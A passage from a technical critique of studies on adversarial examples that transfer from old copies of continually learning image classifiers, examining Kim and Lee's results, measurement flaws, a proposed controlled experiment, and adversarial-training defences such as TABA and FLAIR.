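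Both kinds of similarity and the ratio of success rates increased as the attacker's copy got newer. Calculated from the published FGSM rates, the ratio rose from 0.81 for the first copy to 0.99 for the fourth with iCaRL, and from 0.14 to 0.91 with ER-AML.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. There are only four earlier models for each method, and anything that grows from step to step would correlate with the ratio. One such thing is the number of classes the source model has learned, which also determines which test pictures count. On CIFAR-100, for which Kim and Lee show no similarity scores, the pattern doesn't hold for every method. ER-ACE's FGSM ratio was 1.05 for the first copy and 1.00 for the ninth, although the ninth presumably resembled the final model far more closely.

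Kim and Lee also cite three earlier papers as showing a significant correlation between similarity and transfer. But one of them, Klause and Bunzel's comparison of 20 image networks, found no consistent correlation.

The alignment factor would be a more direct measure than the similarity of weights or features. Demontis and colleagues point out that gradient alignment is very fast to compute and requires no attack. Kim and Lee already had most of what they needed to calculate the alignment, because FGSM uses the gradient of each source model.

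### Evidence that the later model is easier to fool

Kim and Lee argue that similarity can't be the only cause, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer is not. They made PGD examples on the fourth Split-MNIST model and tried them on the fifth, then did the reverse.

| Attack made on → tried on | iCaRL | GDumb | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 → step 5 | 0.941 | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.127 |
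| Step 5 → step 4 | 0.843 | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.094 |

Attacks succeeded more often on the later model with all four methods. For ER-ACE the difference is only one percentage point, and the table gives no error ranges. The relative difference is largest for GDumb, whose examples succeeded more than twice as often forwards as backwards. GDumb trains each network from scratch, so its asymmetry can't come from damage to the weights building up over successive updates. It could come from the later model having two extra classes or fewer stored pictures of each class.

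The asymmetry does not prove that the later model is more fragile, because alignment can depend on which model the attack was made on. In the three-pixel example, the old perturbation had two thirds of a direct attack's strength on the later model. A perturbation made on the later model would change the old model's loss by $2\varepsilon + 1\varepsilon - 1\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon$, half of the possible $4\varepsilon$, because the flipped pixel makes up a larger share of the old gradient than of the new one. PGD uses the signs of the gradient as FGSM does, so Kim and Lee's result could partly reflect this difference in alignment.

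The two models also have different sets of classes. Suppose the last step adds nines. An attack on the fifth model may alter a four until the model classifies it as a nine. The fourth model has no class for nines and may still classify the image as a four. An attack made on the fourth model never has this problem, because the fifth model has every class that the fourth does.

Another explanation, from Demontis and colleagues, is that simpler models make better sources. On the digits and the malware, examples made on the simpler version of a classifier generally transferred better. The simpler version's loss changes less from one training set to another, so an attack is less likely to exploit a quirk of that particular model. The fourth model has fewer classes and, by Kim and Lee's measurements, smaller gradients. Attacks may therefore transfer better from step 4 to step 5 because the fourth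 model is a better source, even if the fifth is no weaker as a target. But Demontis and colleagues varied how strongly they regularized each model and always used two classes, so their result may not apply here.

If it does carry over, it helps explain why the copy's age mattered so little for some methods on CIFAR-100. An older copy is less like the current model, which weakens the attack, but it is also simpler, which strengthens the attack.

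Kim and Lee publish rates for direct attacks only on the final models. Directly attacking every intermediate model would show whether fragility really increases from step to step.

### What the rising gradients measure

Kim and Lee also report two measurements of how the Split-MNIST models changed. One is the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the picture:

$$L_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \nabla_x J(\theta_t, x_i, y_i) \rVert_2$$

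The other measure is the spectral norm of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. It measures how sharply the loss curves when those weights change. Both measures grew over the learning steps. Kim and Lee conclude that the models draw finer and steeper boundaries to fit the new classes, which makes them more vulnerable to the shared directions of attack.

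The first measurement has a serious weakness. The gradient of the usual classification loss is large wherever the model is wrong, whether or not an attacker could easily change its answer. For a choice between two classes, it is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x m$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the true class and $m$ is the margin, the true class's score minus the other's. On a picture that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence, the factor $1-p$ is 0.01. If a later model is just as confident in the wrong answer, the factor is 0.99. The loss gradient is then 99 times as large, although the margin may be exactly as steep as before.

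Forgetting alone could therefore raise $L_t$. Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly with 99% confidence, and their margins are equally steep. If an update makes the model confidently wrong on ten of them and changes nothing else, the average gradient becomes almost eleven times as large. Kim and Lee's attack success rate excludes those ten pictures because it covers only pictures that the final model labels correctly, but their formula for $L_t$ has no such restriction. $L_t$ could therefore rise sharply even if no more attacks succeed.

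Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, found a strong link between gradients and confidence in ordinary networks. As they added training data on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gradients shrank, which they attributed to the models' growing confidence. They reported medians to limit the effect of extreme values, whereas Kim and Lee reported an average.

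In another experiment, Sun and colleagues made their networks wider. The gradients became smaller, and the networks resisted FGSM and PGD better, but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different objective to find a small change that causes a misclassification. A change in gradient size therefore doesn't reliably show how well a model would resist the best available attack.

When the change to each pixel is limited, an attacker's possible gain depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so the Euclidean length in $L_t$ is also not quite the right measure. For example, the gradients $(2, 2, 2)$ and $(6, 0, 0)$ both allow an FGSM attacker a gain of $6\varepsilon$, but their Euclidean lengths are about 3.5 and 6. If a gradient becomes concentrated on fewer pixels while this sum stays the same, Kim and Lee's measure increases but the attacker's possible gain does not.

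The Hessian is less sensitive to confident mistakes. With a standard output layer, its size depends on the model's probabilities and the length of the feature vector, not the true label. It is small when the model is confident, even if the prediction is wrong, and large when the model is uncertain between classes. Its growth may mean that the later models were less certain, which would help an attacker because small margins are easier to overcome. But it could also mean that the feature vectors had become longer, which would not in itself make a picture easier to misclassify. The Hessian would also be of little use for studying iCaRL, which doesn't use its output layer to choose the final label.

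Averaging the gradient of the margin over correctly labelled pictures would remove most of these problems. Such measurements for CIFAR-100, where old attacks did the most damage, would also help.

### Fragility and the number of classes

Models trained only once provide better evidence that extra classes make a classifier easier to attack. Sun and colleagues trained separate networks on progressively larger sets of classes from MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Like Kim and Lee, they attacked only pictures that each network classified correctly. On all three datasets, robustness fell as the number of classes rose, though with some random variation.

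Part of the decline could come from larger training sets, because each added class also brought more training pictures. In the same paper, Sun and colleagues found that, with limited data, adding training pictures at first made a network less robust.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained nine MNIST classifiers, the first on zeros and ones and each later one on one more digit than the last, and attacked them with FGSM. They chose MNIST because a network can reach similar accuracy on two digits and on ten, so differences under attack would not simply reflect a harder task. In one version of the experiment they used every available picture, and in the other they kept the total at 10,000, divided equally among the classes. Robustness fell in both versions as the number of digits grew.

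The control is incomplete because keeping the total fixed reduces the number of pictures of each digit, from 5,000 with two classes to 1,000 with ten. But robustness also fell in the version with all the data, where each digit kept its full set of pictures. Neither a larger training set nor a shortage of examples per class can therefore explain both results. However, Li and colleagues tested each network on all the digits it had been trained on and added the digits in numerical order, so the later digits may have been easier to attack. This leaves open whether pictures of the original classes become more vulnerable, which is what matters for an old adversarial example.

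*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) comes closer to that question by keeping the pictures the same and changing only how finely the labels divide them. One network might distinguish all ten classes, while another distinguishes three and labels the remaining seven "other". An attack counts only if it moves a picture into or out of one particular class, so mistakes among the remaining classes don't count. Robustness still fell significantly as the number of labels grew. This suggests that learning finer distinctions among other classes can weaken the boundary around an existing class.

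Going from ten labels down to six brought little improvement, and clear gains appeared only with four labels or two. If Split-MNIST behaves similarly, most of the added fragility should appear in the first few steps, and the step from eight digits to ten, which Kim and Lee used to compare the two directions, should make little difference. The experiment used at most ten labels, so it can't show what happens between 10 and 100.

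A theoretical argument comes from *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), which proves a limit on how robust any classifier can be when pictures come from a sufficiently smooth process with many underlying dimensions. With five or more equally common classes, the limit gets tighter as the number of classes grows, so small changes that fool the classifier must exist for more of the pictures. The paper notes that earlier bounds had suggested the opposite trend. The limit applies even to the best possible classifier, and real networks may be so much less robust that other causes matter more.

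None of these experiments updates a model in steps. They suggest that a company would face some added fragility even if it retrained from scratch each time, which agrees with GDumb's results. Updating in steps may add more fragility. Kim and Lee cite *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) for the claim that robustness falls as steps and classes accumulate. That paper states a narrower finding, that robustness gained from a defence disappears easily when the network learns new tasks, and an undefended network has little of that robustness to lose.

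### Whether the oldest classes are the easiest to attack

An attacker with an old copy of the model mostly alters pictures from the oldest classes, because those are the ones the copy was trained on. If a continual learner is weakest on those classes, old attacks have an advantage that would not show up in an average over all classes. Khan and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) report this weakness in experiments on MNIST, where a model's earlier tasks were more vulnerable to direct attacks than its recent ones. They call the resulting errors false memories.

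The evidence for this is hard to assess. The main tables average over all the tasks, so any effect of age appears only in the plots for individual classes. Those plots show accuracy under attack, which is lower for an older class if the model has already begun to forget it. An attack might cause errors on the same share of the examples the model still classifies correctly in each task, and still leave the oldest task with the lowest accuracy. The success rate that Kim and Lee use would avoid this problem.

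The tables are ambiguous. Their captions describe the figures as decreases in accuracy, but some are too large to be decreases. In the task-incremental experiments, a method called EWC Online had an accuracy of 98.2% on unaltered pictures, but the decrease listed for the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack is 98.6%, which is more than the original accuracy.

The class-incremental results make more sense as the accuracy left after each attack than as decreases in accuracy. On that reading, iCaRL scored 90.4% on unaltered pictures and would have fallen to 0.5%, 3.7% and 0.1% under the three untargeted attacks. Decreases that small would mean that the attacks had almost no effect, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. The targeted Carlini–Wagner figure of 10.0% is also plausible as remaining accuracy, because a model that assigned every digit to the target class would be right about a tenth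 of the time.

The finding about older tasks may still be correct, and it would help explain why Kim and Lee's first ER-ACE copy appeared to outperform the current weights on CIFAR-100. A direct attack on only the ten oldest classes would show whether it is correct.

### Whether preserving knowledge preserves weaknesses

Continual learning methods try to keep a model's answers for old classes the same. If a method also does this for adversarial pictures, old attacks will still work. Goswami and colleagues give some evidence that distillation has this effect. They compared how far pictures lay from an old class's average before an update with how far they lay from its true new average afterwards. The two distances were correlated for both ordinary and adversarial pictures, so in their experiments the update moved both kinds in much the same way.

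Liu and colleagues' attack relies on a stronger assumption, that distillation preserves the first model's gradients, but they do not measure whether it does. Matching the old model's outputs on a set of pictures does not force the gradients to match, because two functions can agree at every training point and still have different slopes. In practice, the new network starts from the old weights, and little in its training pushes it to change gradients that the loss does not measure, so many of them probably survive.

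The results by learning method only partly support the idea that attacks last longer on models that forget less. Fine-tuned models can't be used to test this because they forget the target class itself. Across the other eight methods, based on Liu and colleagues' figures, average accuracy on unaltered pictures and MI-FGSM's success have a correlation of −0.07 on CIFAR-100 and 0.35 on ImageNet-100.

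PODNet accounts for much of that weakness. Without it the correlations rise to 0.71 and 0.85, but they then rest on seven methods and omit the most interesting case, since MI-FGSM did best against PODNet. Average accuracy is also an imperfect measure of memory because it depends on how well a model learns new classes as well as how well it retains old ones.

The contrast between PODNet and iCaRL suggests that an old attack's success depends on how a method preserves old knowledge. PODNet limits changes to more of the network, so more of the computation that an attack exploits stays in place. iCaRL was more accurate on CIFAR-100, yet MI-FGSM succeeded less than half as often against it. A model can therefore retain its old classes reasonably well without remaining as vulnerable to old targeted attacks. iCaRL's advantage is much less clear for untargeted attacks, because Kim and Lee's old FGSM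 examples still often fooled its final model.

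## What the published measurements compare, and the static control they lack

Each row of Kim and Lee's results tests one final model against attackers who hold copies from different steps and who alter different sets of images. No adversarial example is tracked across successive versions of the model. The results are good evidence that attackers can use old copies to fool the final model on CIFAR-100. They are weaker evidence of how quickly old examples become less effective, and they don't show whether continual learning is the reason the examples keep working.

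### A different set of pictures for each copy

On CIFAR-100, the first copy's success rate covers pictures from 10 classes, while the direct attack's rate covers all 100. With iCaRL and FGSM, these rates are 0.697 and 0.836. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of using an old copy unless the direct attack works as well on the ten oldest classes as on the other ninety.

The published rates leave that open. Suppose a tenth of the pictures that the final model recognises belong to the ten oldest classes. The direct attack might fool it on all of those and 82% of the rest, or on half of those and 87% of the rest. Both cases average about 0.836. On the oldest classes, an attack made on an old copy would do 30 points worse than the direct attack in the first case and 20 points better in the second. If Khan and colleagues are right that older tasks are easier to attack, the first case is closer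 to the truth, and Kim and Lee understate how much an attacker loses by using an old copy.

The mismatch is smaller for newer copies. The ninth copy's pictures leave out only the last ten classes, so its rate is the fairest to compare with the direct rate, but that copy is only one step old.

The similarity analysis on Split-MNIST has the same mismatch, because the ratio for the first copy divides a rate measured on two digits by a rate measured on ten.

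Kim and Lee could fix this with little work by scoring all their attacks on pictures from the first ten classes alone. They would not need to make new examples, because they also used every copy after the first on pictures from those classes.

### One final model and no error ranges

To measure how long an attack lasts, a researcher would make an example at step 1 and test it at every later step. Kim and Lee tested their examples only at the last step, so an attack that failed at step 4 and recovered by step 10 would look as if it had worked all along. All the rates in a row also depend on the same final model, so if training left that model unusually fragile, they would all be too high. Liu and colleagues follow each perturbation through all ten steps, but they count only predictions of the target label.

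Kim and Lee report no repeated runs with other random seeds or class orders. They also don't publish the accuracy of their final models, so the number of pictures used to calculate each rate is unknown. If the final model still recognises 300 of the 1,000 test pictures from the first ten classes, a rate of 0.70 has a margin of error of about five percentage points just from the choice of test pictures. With 100 recognised pictures, the margin is about nine points. Either margin is larger than the gap of about one point between ER-AML's oldest copy and its current weights under FGSM. Variation between training runs would add to this uncertainty.

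### A weak version of PGD

Kim and Lee cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) for their PGD attack, but they used smaller steps than that paper did. Their steps add up to exactly the perturbation budget, so if a gradient changes sign along the way, there are no extra steps to make up the lost distance.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, so the steps total a third more than the budget. Their strongest test on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps of 2 within a budget of 8 (on a 0 to 255 scale), five times the budget in total. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used 40 steps totalling twice the budget. A later version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* explains why the steps total more than the budget. With 100 steps totalling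 2.5 times the budget, the attack can reach the edge of the allowed region from any starting point and still move along it.

The difference between FGSM and PGD probably matters. On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 27.5% accuracy under FGSM and 1.2% under a seven-step PGD attack. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, PGD's direct success rate was 3 to 6 points higher than FGSM's for three of the learning methods and 14 points higher for GDumb. But on MNIST, FGSM did slightly better than PGD against GDumb and ER-ACE.

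Kim and Lee judge old examples against a direct attack, so a weak direct attack makes the old examples look more effective. An attacker would use whichever attack works best with the weights they have. The next table therefore compares the best attack from the first copy with the best direct attack, both on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Best from step 1 | Best direct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 0.702 (PGD) | 0.928 (AutoAttack) | 0.226 |
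| GDumb | 0.706 (PGD) | 0.968 (AutoAttack) | 0.262 |
| ER-ACE | 0.840 (PGD) | 0.862 (AutoAttack) | 0.022 |
| ER-AML | 0.736 (PGD) | 0.835 (AutoAttack) | 0.099 |

On this comparison, an attacker with an old copy does 23 points worse against iCaRL and 26 points worse against GDumb, so "comparable" overstates the similarity for both, though it still fits ER-ACE. These differences are uncertain too, because the two columns cover different pictures, and a stronger PGD attack from the first copy might narrow them.

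### Why AutoAttack examples transfer less

The explanation suggested earlier, that AutoAttack stops as soon as a picture crosses a boundary, is conjecture because Kim and Lee don't report how far past the boundary the altered pictures were.

Results from separately trained networks offer some support for it. When Mądry and colleagues made adversarial examples on one undefended CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another of the same design, the second network's accuracy fell to 32.9% with FGSM and 6.6% with PGD. PGD was the stronger direct attack and also transferred better, so a strong attack doesn't have to transfer badly. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* found the opposite pattern, with stronger attacks transferring worse. PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, whereas AutoAttack needs only one misclassification to succeed.

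A second possibility is that Kim and Lee submitted the unaltered picture to the final model when none of AutoAttack's four attacks fooled the source model. They don't say what they submitted in those cases. An unaltered picture would always count as a failed attack, because their measure includes only pictures that the final model labels correctly when unaltered. FGSM, by contrast, changes every picture, and some changes that don't fool the source model may still fool the final model.

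This would matter most where the source model is hard to attack. On MNIST, AutoAttack examples from the first step fooled the final GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML models at rates of 0.004 to 0.006, compared with 0.020 to 0.087 for FGSM. This probably explains less on CIFAR-100, where direct attacks succeed easily.

Neither conjecture explains why the first iCaRL copy, at 0.648 on CIFAR-100, did so much better than the other three. Perhaps the final iCaRL model has smaller margins on its old classes. Researchers could check this by letting AutoAttack's component attacks continue after the first error and recording how many more of the resulting images transfer.

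### Strange success rates on MNIST

At a budget of 0.3, direct attacks on the MNIST models trained with GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML succeeded less than 19% of the time, although none of the models had a defence. Two networks trained once on all ten digits did far worse. The undefended network that Mądry and colleagues trained fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM with the same budget, so the attack succeeded on at least 93% of the pictures that the network had recognised. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023) reports a fall from 99.22% to 1.18% under PGD, also at 0.3.

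The architecture may explain part of the gap, since Kim and Lee used a multi-layer perceptron and Mądry and colleagues used a convolutional network. But Kim and Lee also used perceptrons for iCaRL, where the direct attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.953, about the rate one would expect from the static results.

Misleading gradients are another possible explanation. A later version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes MNIST networks that seemed to resist PGD when the budget limited the overall length of the change, but were much more fragile against an attack that used no gradients. Misleading gradients are unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, Square, and still succeeded at most 19% of the time against the three models.

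The attack budget of 0.3 may also have been smaller than it looks. Programs often rescale MNIST pictures before training by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. If the attack applied its budget to rescaled pictures, it was only about 0.09 on the original scale. Kim and Lee don't mention rescaling, so this is a guess. The same rescaling would presumably have weakened the attacks on iCaRL too.

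The iCaRL rates are also odd because FGSM and PGD have the same success rate to three decimal places for all five copies. The small steps could explain this if no gradient changed sign along the way. But AutoAttack also matches them, at 0.774 for the first copy and 0.953 for the direct attack, even though it uses different losses and stops early.

All three attacks could have the same success rate because the final iCaRL model gives nearly every altered picture the same label, say "8". Any attack would then fail only on pictures of real eights, regardless of how it altered them. A fault in the evaluation program could also produce identical rates. Kim and Lee announce public code for their experiments, under the name CSAT, and rerunning the experiments and listing the predicted labels should distinguish these two explanations.

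Kim and Lee's explanation of why old attacks keep working relies on measurements from the Split-MNIST models, which respond strangely even to direct attacks. Those measurements are the similarity scores, the comparison of forward and backward transfer, and the rising gradients. The transfer rates on CIFAR-100 don't depend on that explanation.

### GDumb as an accidental control

GDumb retrains from scratch, so it comes close to a control for inherited weights. On CIFAR-100, its FGSM rates for the first two copies are slightly higher than iCaRL's. They should be clearly lower if inherited weights were the main reason that FGSM examples keep working after later learning steps.

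iCaRL's rates do pull ahead from the third copy on, and reach 0.802 by the eighth, against 0.713 for GDumb. Inheritance may explain that lead, although the final iCaRL model may also just be easier to fool. AutoAttack gives a larger difference, 0.648 against 0.110 for the first copy. Inherited weights may thus matter more for examples that lie close to a boundary than for the cruder ones that FGSM makes.

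GDumb is an imperfect control. Once a learning step is over, no new pictures of its classes arrive and the memory can only discard the ones it has, so the final network's pictures of an earlier class are a subset of those that earlier networks learned from. Kim and Lee also don't say whether each GDumb network began with fresh random weights or the same ones. Identical starting weights would make the networks more alike than independent ones.

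A GDumb network also learns only from its small memory, so its final model may be weak enough to misclassify pictures after almost any disturbance. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full 8/255. If random changes of that size fooled the model half the time, most of the apparent transfer would have nothing to do with the old copy's weights. The FGSM rates for the first eight copies show no steady trend, which would be consistent with this explanation because random noise works equally well whichever copy the attacker holds. The low AutoAttack rate for the first copy is evidence against it, at least if those pictures were changed by most of the allowed amount. Kim and Lee did not test random noise, so the question remains open for all four methods.

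The results for the ninth GDumb copy are even harder to explain. Its FGSM examples scored higher than the direct attack (0.972 against 0.802), and so did its PGD examples (0.980 against 0.944), but its AutoAttack examples scored lower (0.727 against 0.968).

The different sets of pictures can't plausibly explain the FGSM result. The direct rate covers the ninth copy's 90 classes and the ten newest ones. If the direct attack also reached 0.972 on the first 90, those classes could supply at most $0.802/0.972$, or 82.5%, of the pictures the final model recognises. The ten newest classes would then have to supply at least 17.5%, even if the direct attack failed on every one of their pictures. GDumb balances its memory between classes, so its design doesn't favour the newest ones.

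A mix-up of saved files doesn't explain the result well either, because FGSM would have scored close to the direct rate of 0.802 if the file for step 9 had held the final model. Several runs with different seeds would show whether the ninth copy was a fluke.

### What separately trained networks show

Examples made on another network can beat direct ones even without continual learning, so the success of old examples is less strange than it may seem. Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in two sizes from independent random starting weights. They attacked each network both directly and with examples made on another network of the same size, using Kim and Lee's budget of 8/255. The table gives the smallest share of previously correct answers that each undefended network could have lost, calculated from the accuracy figures.

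| Network | FGSM, direct | FGSM, transferred | PGD, direct | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70% | 65% | 99% | 93% |
| Wide | 66% | 78% | 96% | 100% |

On the wide network, adversarial examples made with a different model did more damage than those made with the network's own weights. On the simple network, examples made with its own weights did more damage, as is more usual, but the transferred examples still kept over 90% of their strength.

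FGSM examples made against the first CIFAR-100 models, saved nine learning steps earlier, fooled the final models 70% to 84% of the time. The nearest published figures to a static control come from two networks that share no weights, each trained once on all its classes. FGSM examples transferred between them 65% to 78% of the time. The ranges overlap, so the headline FGSM rates are about what ordinary transfer would produce and don't show any added danger from continual learning.

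The comparison is rough because CIFAR-10 has a tenth as many classes, and the networks trained on it recognised more than 92% of unaltered pictures. A hundred-class model that learns in steps is usually much less accurate, and its smaller margins might make it easier to fool with adversarial examples from any source. Mądry and colleagues also chose networks of the same design because they expected these to be the worst case for transfer. The static figures weaken the claim that the danger comes from updating one model in steps, but a leaked copy is dangerous to an operator whether or not continual learning adds to the danger.

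### The experiment that would decide the matter

A better experiment would test examples made at every step against every later model. With ten learning steps, that gives 45 pairs of source and later model, plus ten direct attacks. This takes less computation than 55 separate attacks would, because the researchers make each set of examples only once and then classify the same pictures with each later model.

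All the rates should come from one set of pictures, $S$, taken from the first ten classes. If $S$ contains only the pictures that every tested model labels correctly when unaltered, the untargeted rate for examples made on model $f_a$ and tried on any model $h$ is

$$R(f_a \to h) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x'_a) \neq y\big]$$

Every pair now has the same denominator, but $S$ leaves out the pictures that at least one model has forgotten, which are probably the easiest to attack. The researchers should therefore also publish the label that each model gives to every picture from those classes, before and after the alteration.

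Researchers would make one set of untargeted examples and another aimed at a target class from the first step. For the targeted set, the labels show both whether each picture was classified as its target and whether it was misclassified at all. The main attack should be PGD with steps totalling about 2.5 times the budget, several random starting points and no early stopping. AutoAttack would give the direct rate for comparison. Budgets below 8/255 would also help, because two models can't be told apart if both fail on nearly every picture.

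Each learning method needs several random seeds and several class orders, so that rabbits come first in some runs and last in others. The three controls are:

- Random noise that moves each pixel value up or down by the full budget. This measures how often any change of that size causes an error.
- A jointly trained model for each step, trained from scratch on all the data for the classes so far. It has the same possible answers as the later model but inherits no weights and has forgotten nothing.
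- An independent continual run, with the same method, pictures and class order but new starting weights. It has been through the same updates as the later model without sharing weights with the attacker's copy.

Suppose that, at step 10, examples made against the first copy fool the later model on 75% of the pictures, the independent run on 60% and the joint model on 50%. Noise fools both the later model and the joint model on 15%, and the direct rate is 90%. Ordinary transfer then accounts for roughly 35 points beyond the effect of noise. Learning in steps adds another 10, perhaps by making the model more fragile, and inherited weights account for the last 15. These effects may not simply add up, but the differences would at least show which of them is large.

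| Result on the same pictures | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Untargeted success on later models stays near the direct rate and far above noise | Old examples keep working |
| Targeted and untargeted success both fall, and most pictures regain their true labels | Examples lose their force as classes are added |
| Success is about the same on the later model, the joint model and the independent run | Ordinary transfer between related models |
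| Success is clearly higher on the later model than on the joint model and the independent run | Inherited weights make old attacks last |

The first and third results could occur together, since one is about whether old attacks work and the other is about why. If only the targeted rate fell, Kim and Lee could be right, and so could Liu and colleagues. Fragility would show up as a rise in the noise and direct rates from step to step. If the joint models became just as fragile, the growing number of classes would be a more likely cause than the repeated updates.

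## Whether robust training or a different way of updating stops old attacks

An operator who suspects that an old copy has leaked can try to make every new version harder to fool or give each version different weak points from the last. Adversarial training is the usual way to make a model harder to fool. Kim and Lee tested three forms of it against adversarial examples made against earlier copies. All three lowered the attacks' success rate but did not stop them. Researchers have tested most other defences for continual learners only on direct attacks.

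In adversarial training, the trainer attacks each training picture with the current weights and then trains the network to give the altered picture its correct label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack, in practice several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer minimum is ordinary training. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to the one each batch already needs, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. The extra computing matters more in continual learning than for a model trained once, because saving computing is one of the main reasons to update a model in steps.

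### Why robustness is harder to keep

A network that learns new classes forgets its robustness along with its accuracy. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, illustrate this with an attacked photograph of a dog, which the model gets wrong only after a later learning step. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, measured the loss with a score they call robust backward transfer:

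$$\text{R-BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(RA_{T,t} - RA_{t,t}\big)$$

Here $RA_{i,t}$ is the model's accuracy under PGD, after step $i$, on the classes it learned at step $t$. On CIFAR-10 split into five steps, plain adversarial training without stored pictures scored −72.36, meaning the model lost an average of 72 percentage points of this accuracy on each earlier pair of classes. With 2,000 stored pictures, the average loss was still 59 points.

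Much of the drop in robustness is ordinary forgetting. Without stored pictures, the final model labelled only 18.98% of unaltered pictures correctly, about what it would score if it recognised only the two newest classes. The robustness score therefore doesn't show how much robustness fades on pictures the model still classifies correctly.

Adversarial training also makes ordinary forgetting worse. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (ICCV 2025), Mi, Tang and colleagues added it to a replay method with 200 stored CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.27% to 17.86%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 48.80% to 28.18%.

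Their explanation is that an attack on a picture from a new class often pushes it towards an old class. With the usual loss, training lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to the probability the model gives that class. Suppose the model gives an unaltered picture of a streetcar a 5% probability of being a train, and the attacked version 50%. Training on the attacked version then lowers the "train" score ten times as much as training on the unaltered one. After many such corrections, the model may also fail to recognize real trains.

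The small number of stored pictures adds to the problem. Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning*, note that each training picture produces one attacked picture, so nearly all the attacked pictures come from the new classes. The old classes have few clean pictures to keep their boundaries from shifting. In a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes of equal size, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 43.6% to 69.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. When the classes were in a ratio of one to nine, it raised accuracy under attack only from 46.2% to 52.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.6 points.

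Mi and colleagues also found that the gradients of a robust continual learner point in quite different directions from those of a robust model trained jointly. They call this gradient obfuscation and attribute it to overfitting on the few stored pictures. Misleading gradients can make a direct attack fail on a model that is still easy to fool. An attacker with an earlier copy of the model could take better gradients from that copy, so a defence might look stronger in direct tests than it is against old examples.

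AutoAttack gives some protection against this mistake because one of its components doesn't use gradients. The replay model with 200 stored pictures shows little sign of misleading gradients, since its accuracy was 16.94% under AutoAttack and 17.86% under PGD. The gap is much larger for the models that Bai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. One of them scored 38.41% under a seven-step PGD attack and 19.74% under AutoAttack.

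### How TABA and FLAIR work

Bai and colleagues proposed task-aware boundary augmentation, or TABA, to keep the boundaries between old and new classes from moving. It starts from iCaRL with adversarial training. During each pass through the data, it records the pictures whose attacked versions the model got wrong, since these probably lie near a boundary. In the next pass it blends a stored picture from this group with a new one:

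$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{new}}, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{new}}$$

The method blends a stored picture with a new one, using a weight $\lambda$ between 0.45 and 0.55. If the stored picture shows a rabbit and the new one a streetcar, the model should score the blend as about half rabbit and half streetcar. The trainer then makes an adversarial example from the blend and trains on it. Because every blend contains a stored picture, the method also partly offsets the imbalance between old and new classes.

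On CIFAR-100 learned in five steps, standard iCaRL had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, iCaRL with adversarial training had 9.99%, and TABA had 11.21%. Adversarial training therefore accounted for most of the gain, and TABA's blending added about one percentage point. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 58.31% with standard iCaRL to 46.67% with adversarial training and 45.16% with TABA.

Cho and colleagues could not reproduce even that point. No public code existed, so they wrote their own version. On CIFAR-10 it scored 18.45% under AutoAttack with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 24.18% with $\lambda$ at 0, a setting that removes the method's central idea because the blend contains only the new picture. Their version of iCaRL with adversarial training and no blending scored higher still, at 25.87%. Differences in training details may explain the disagreement, but the case for blending is weak.

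Their own method, FLAIR, tries to preserve the way the previous model responded to attacks. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(f_t^{\text{new}}(x'),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f_t^{\text{old}}(x'),\,f_{t-1}(x')\big) + \beta\,D\big(\Delta f_t,\,\Delta f_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the training picture $x$ after an attack, $f_t^{\text{new}}$ and $f_t^{\text{old}}$ are the current model's outputs for new and old classes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first part trains the model on the new classes without adjusting the old classes' scores, which avoids the excessive corrections to "train" in the streetcar example. The second part is distillation on attacked pictures. The third compares how the attack changes the outputs of the current and previous models, where the change is $\Delta f = f(x') - f(x)$.

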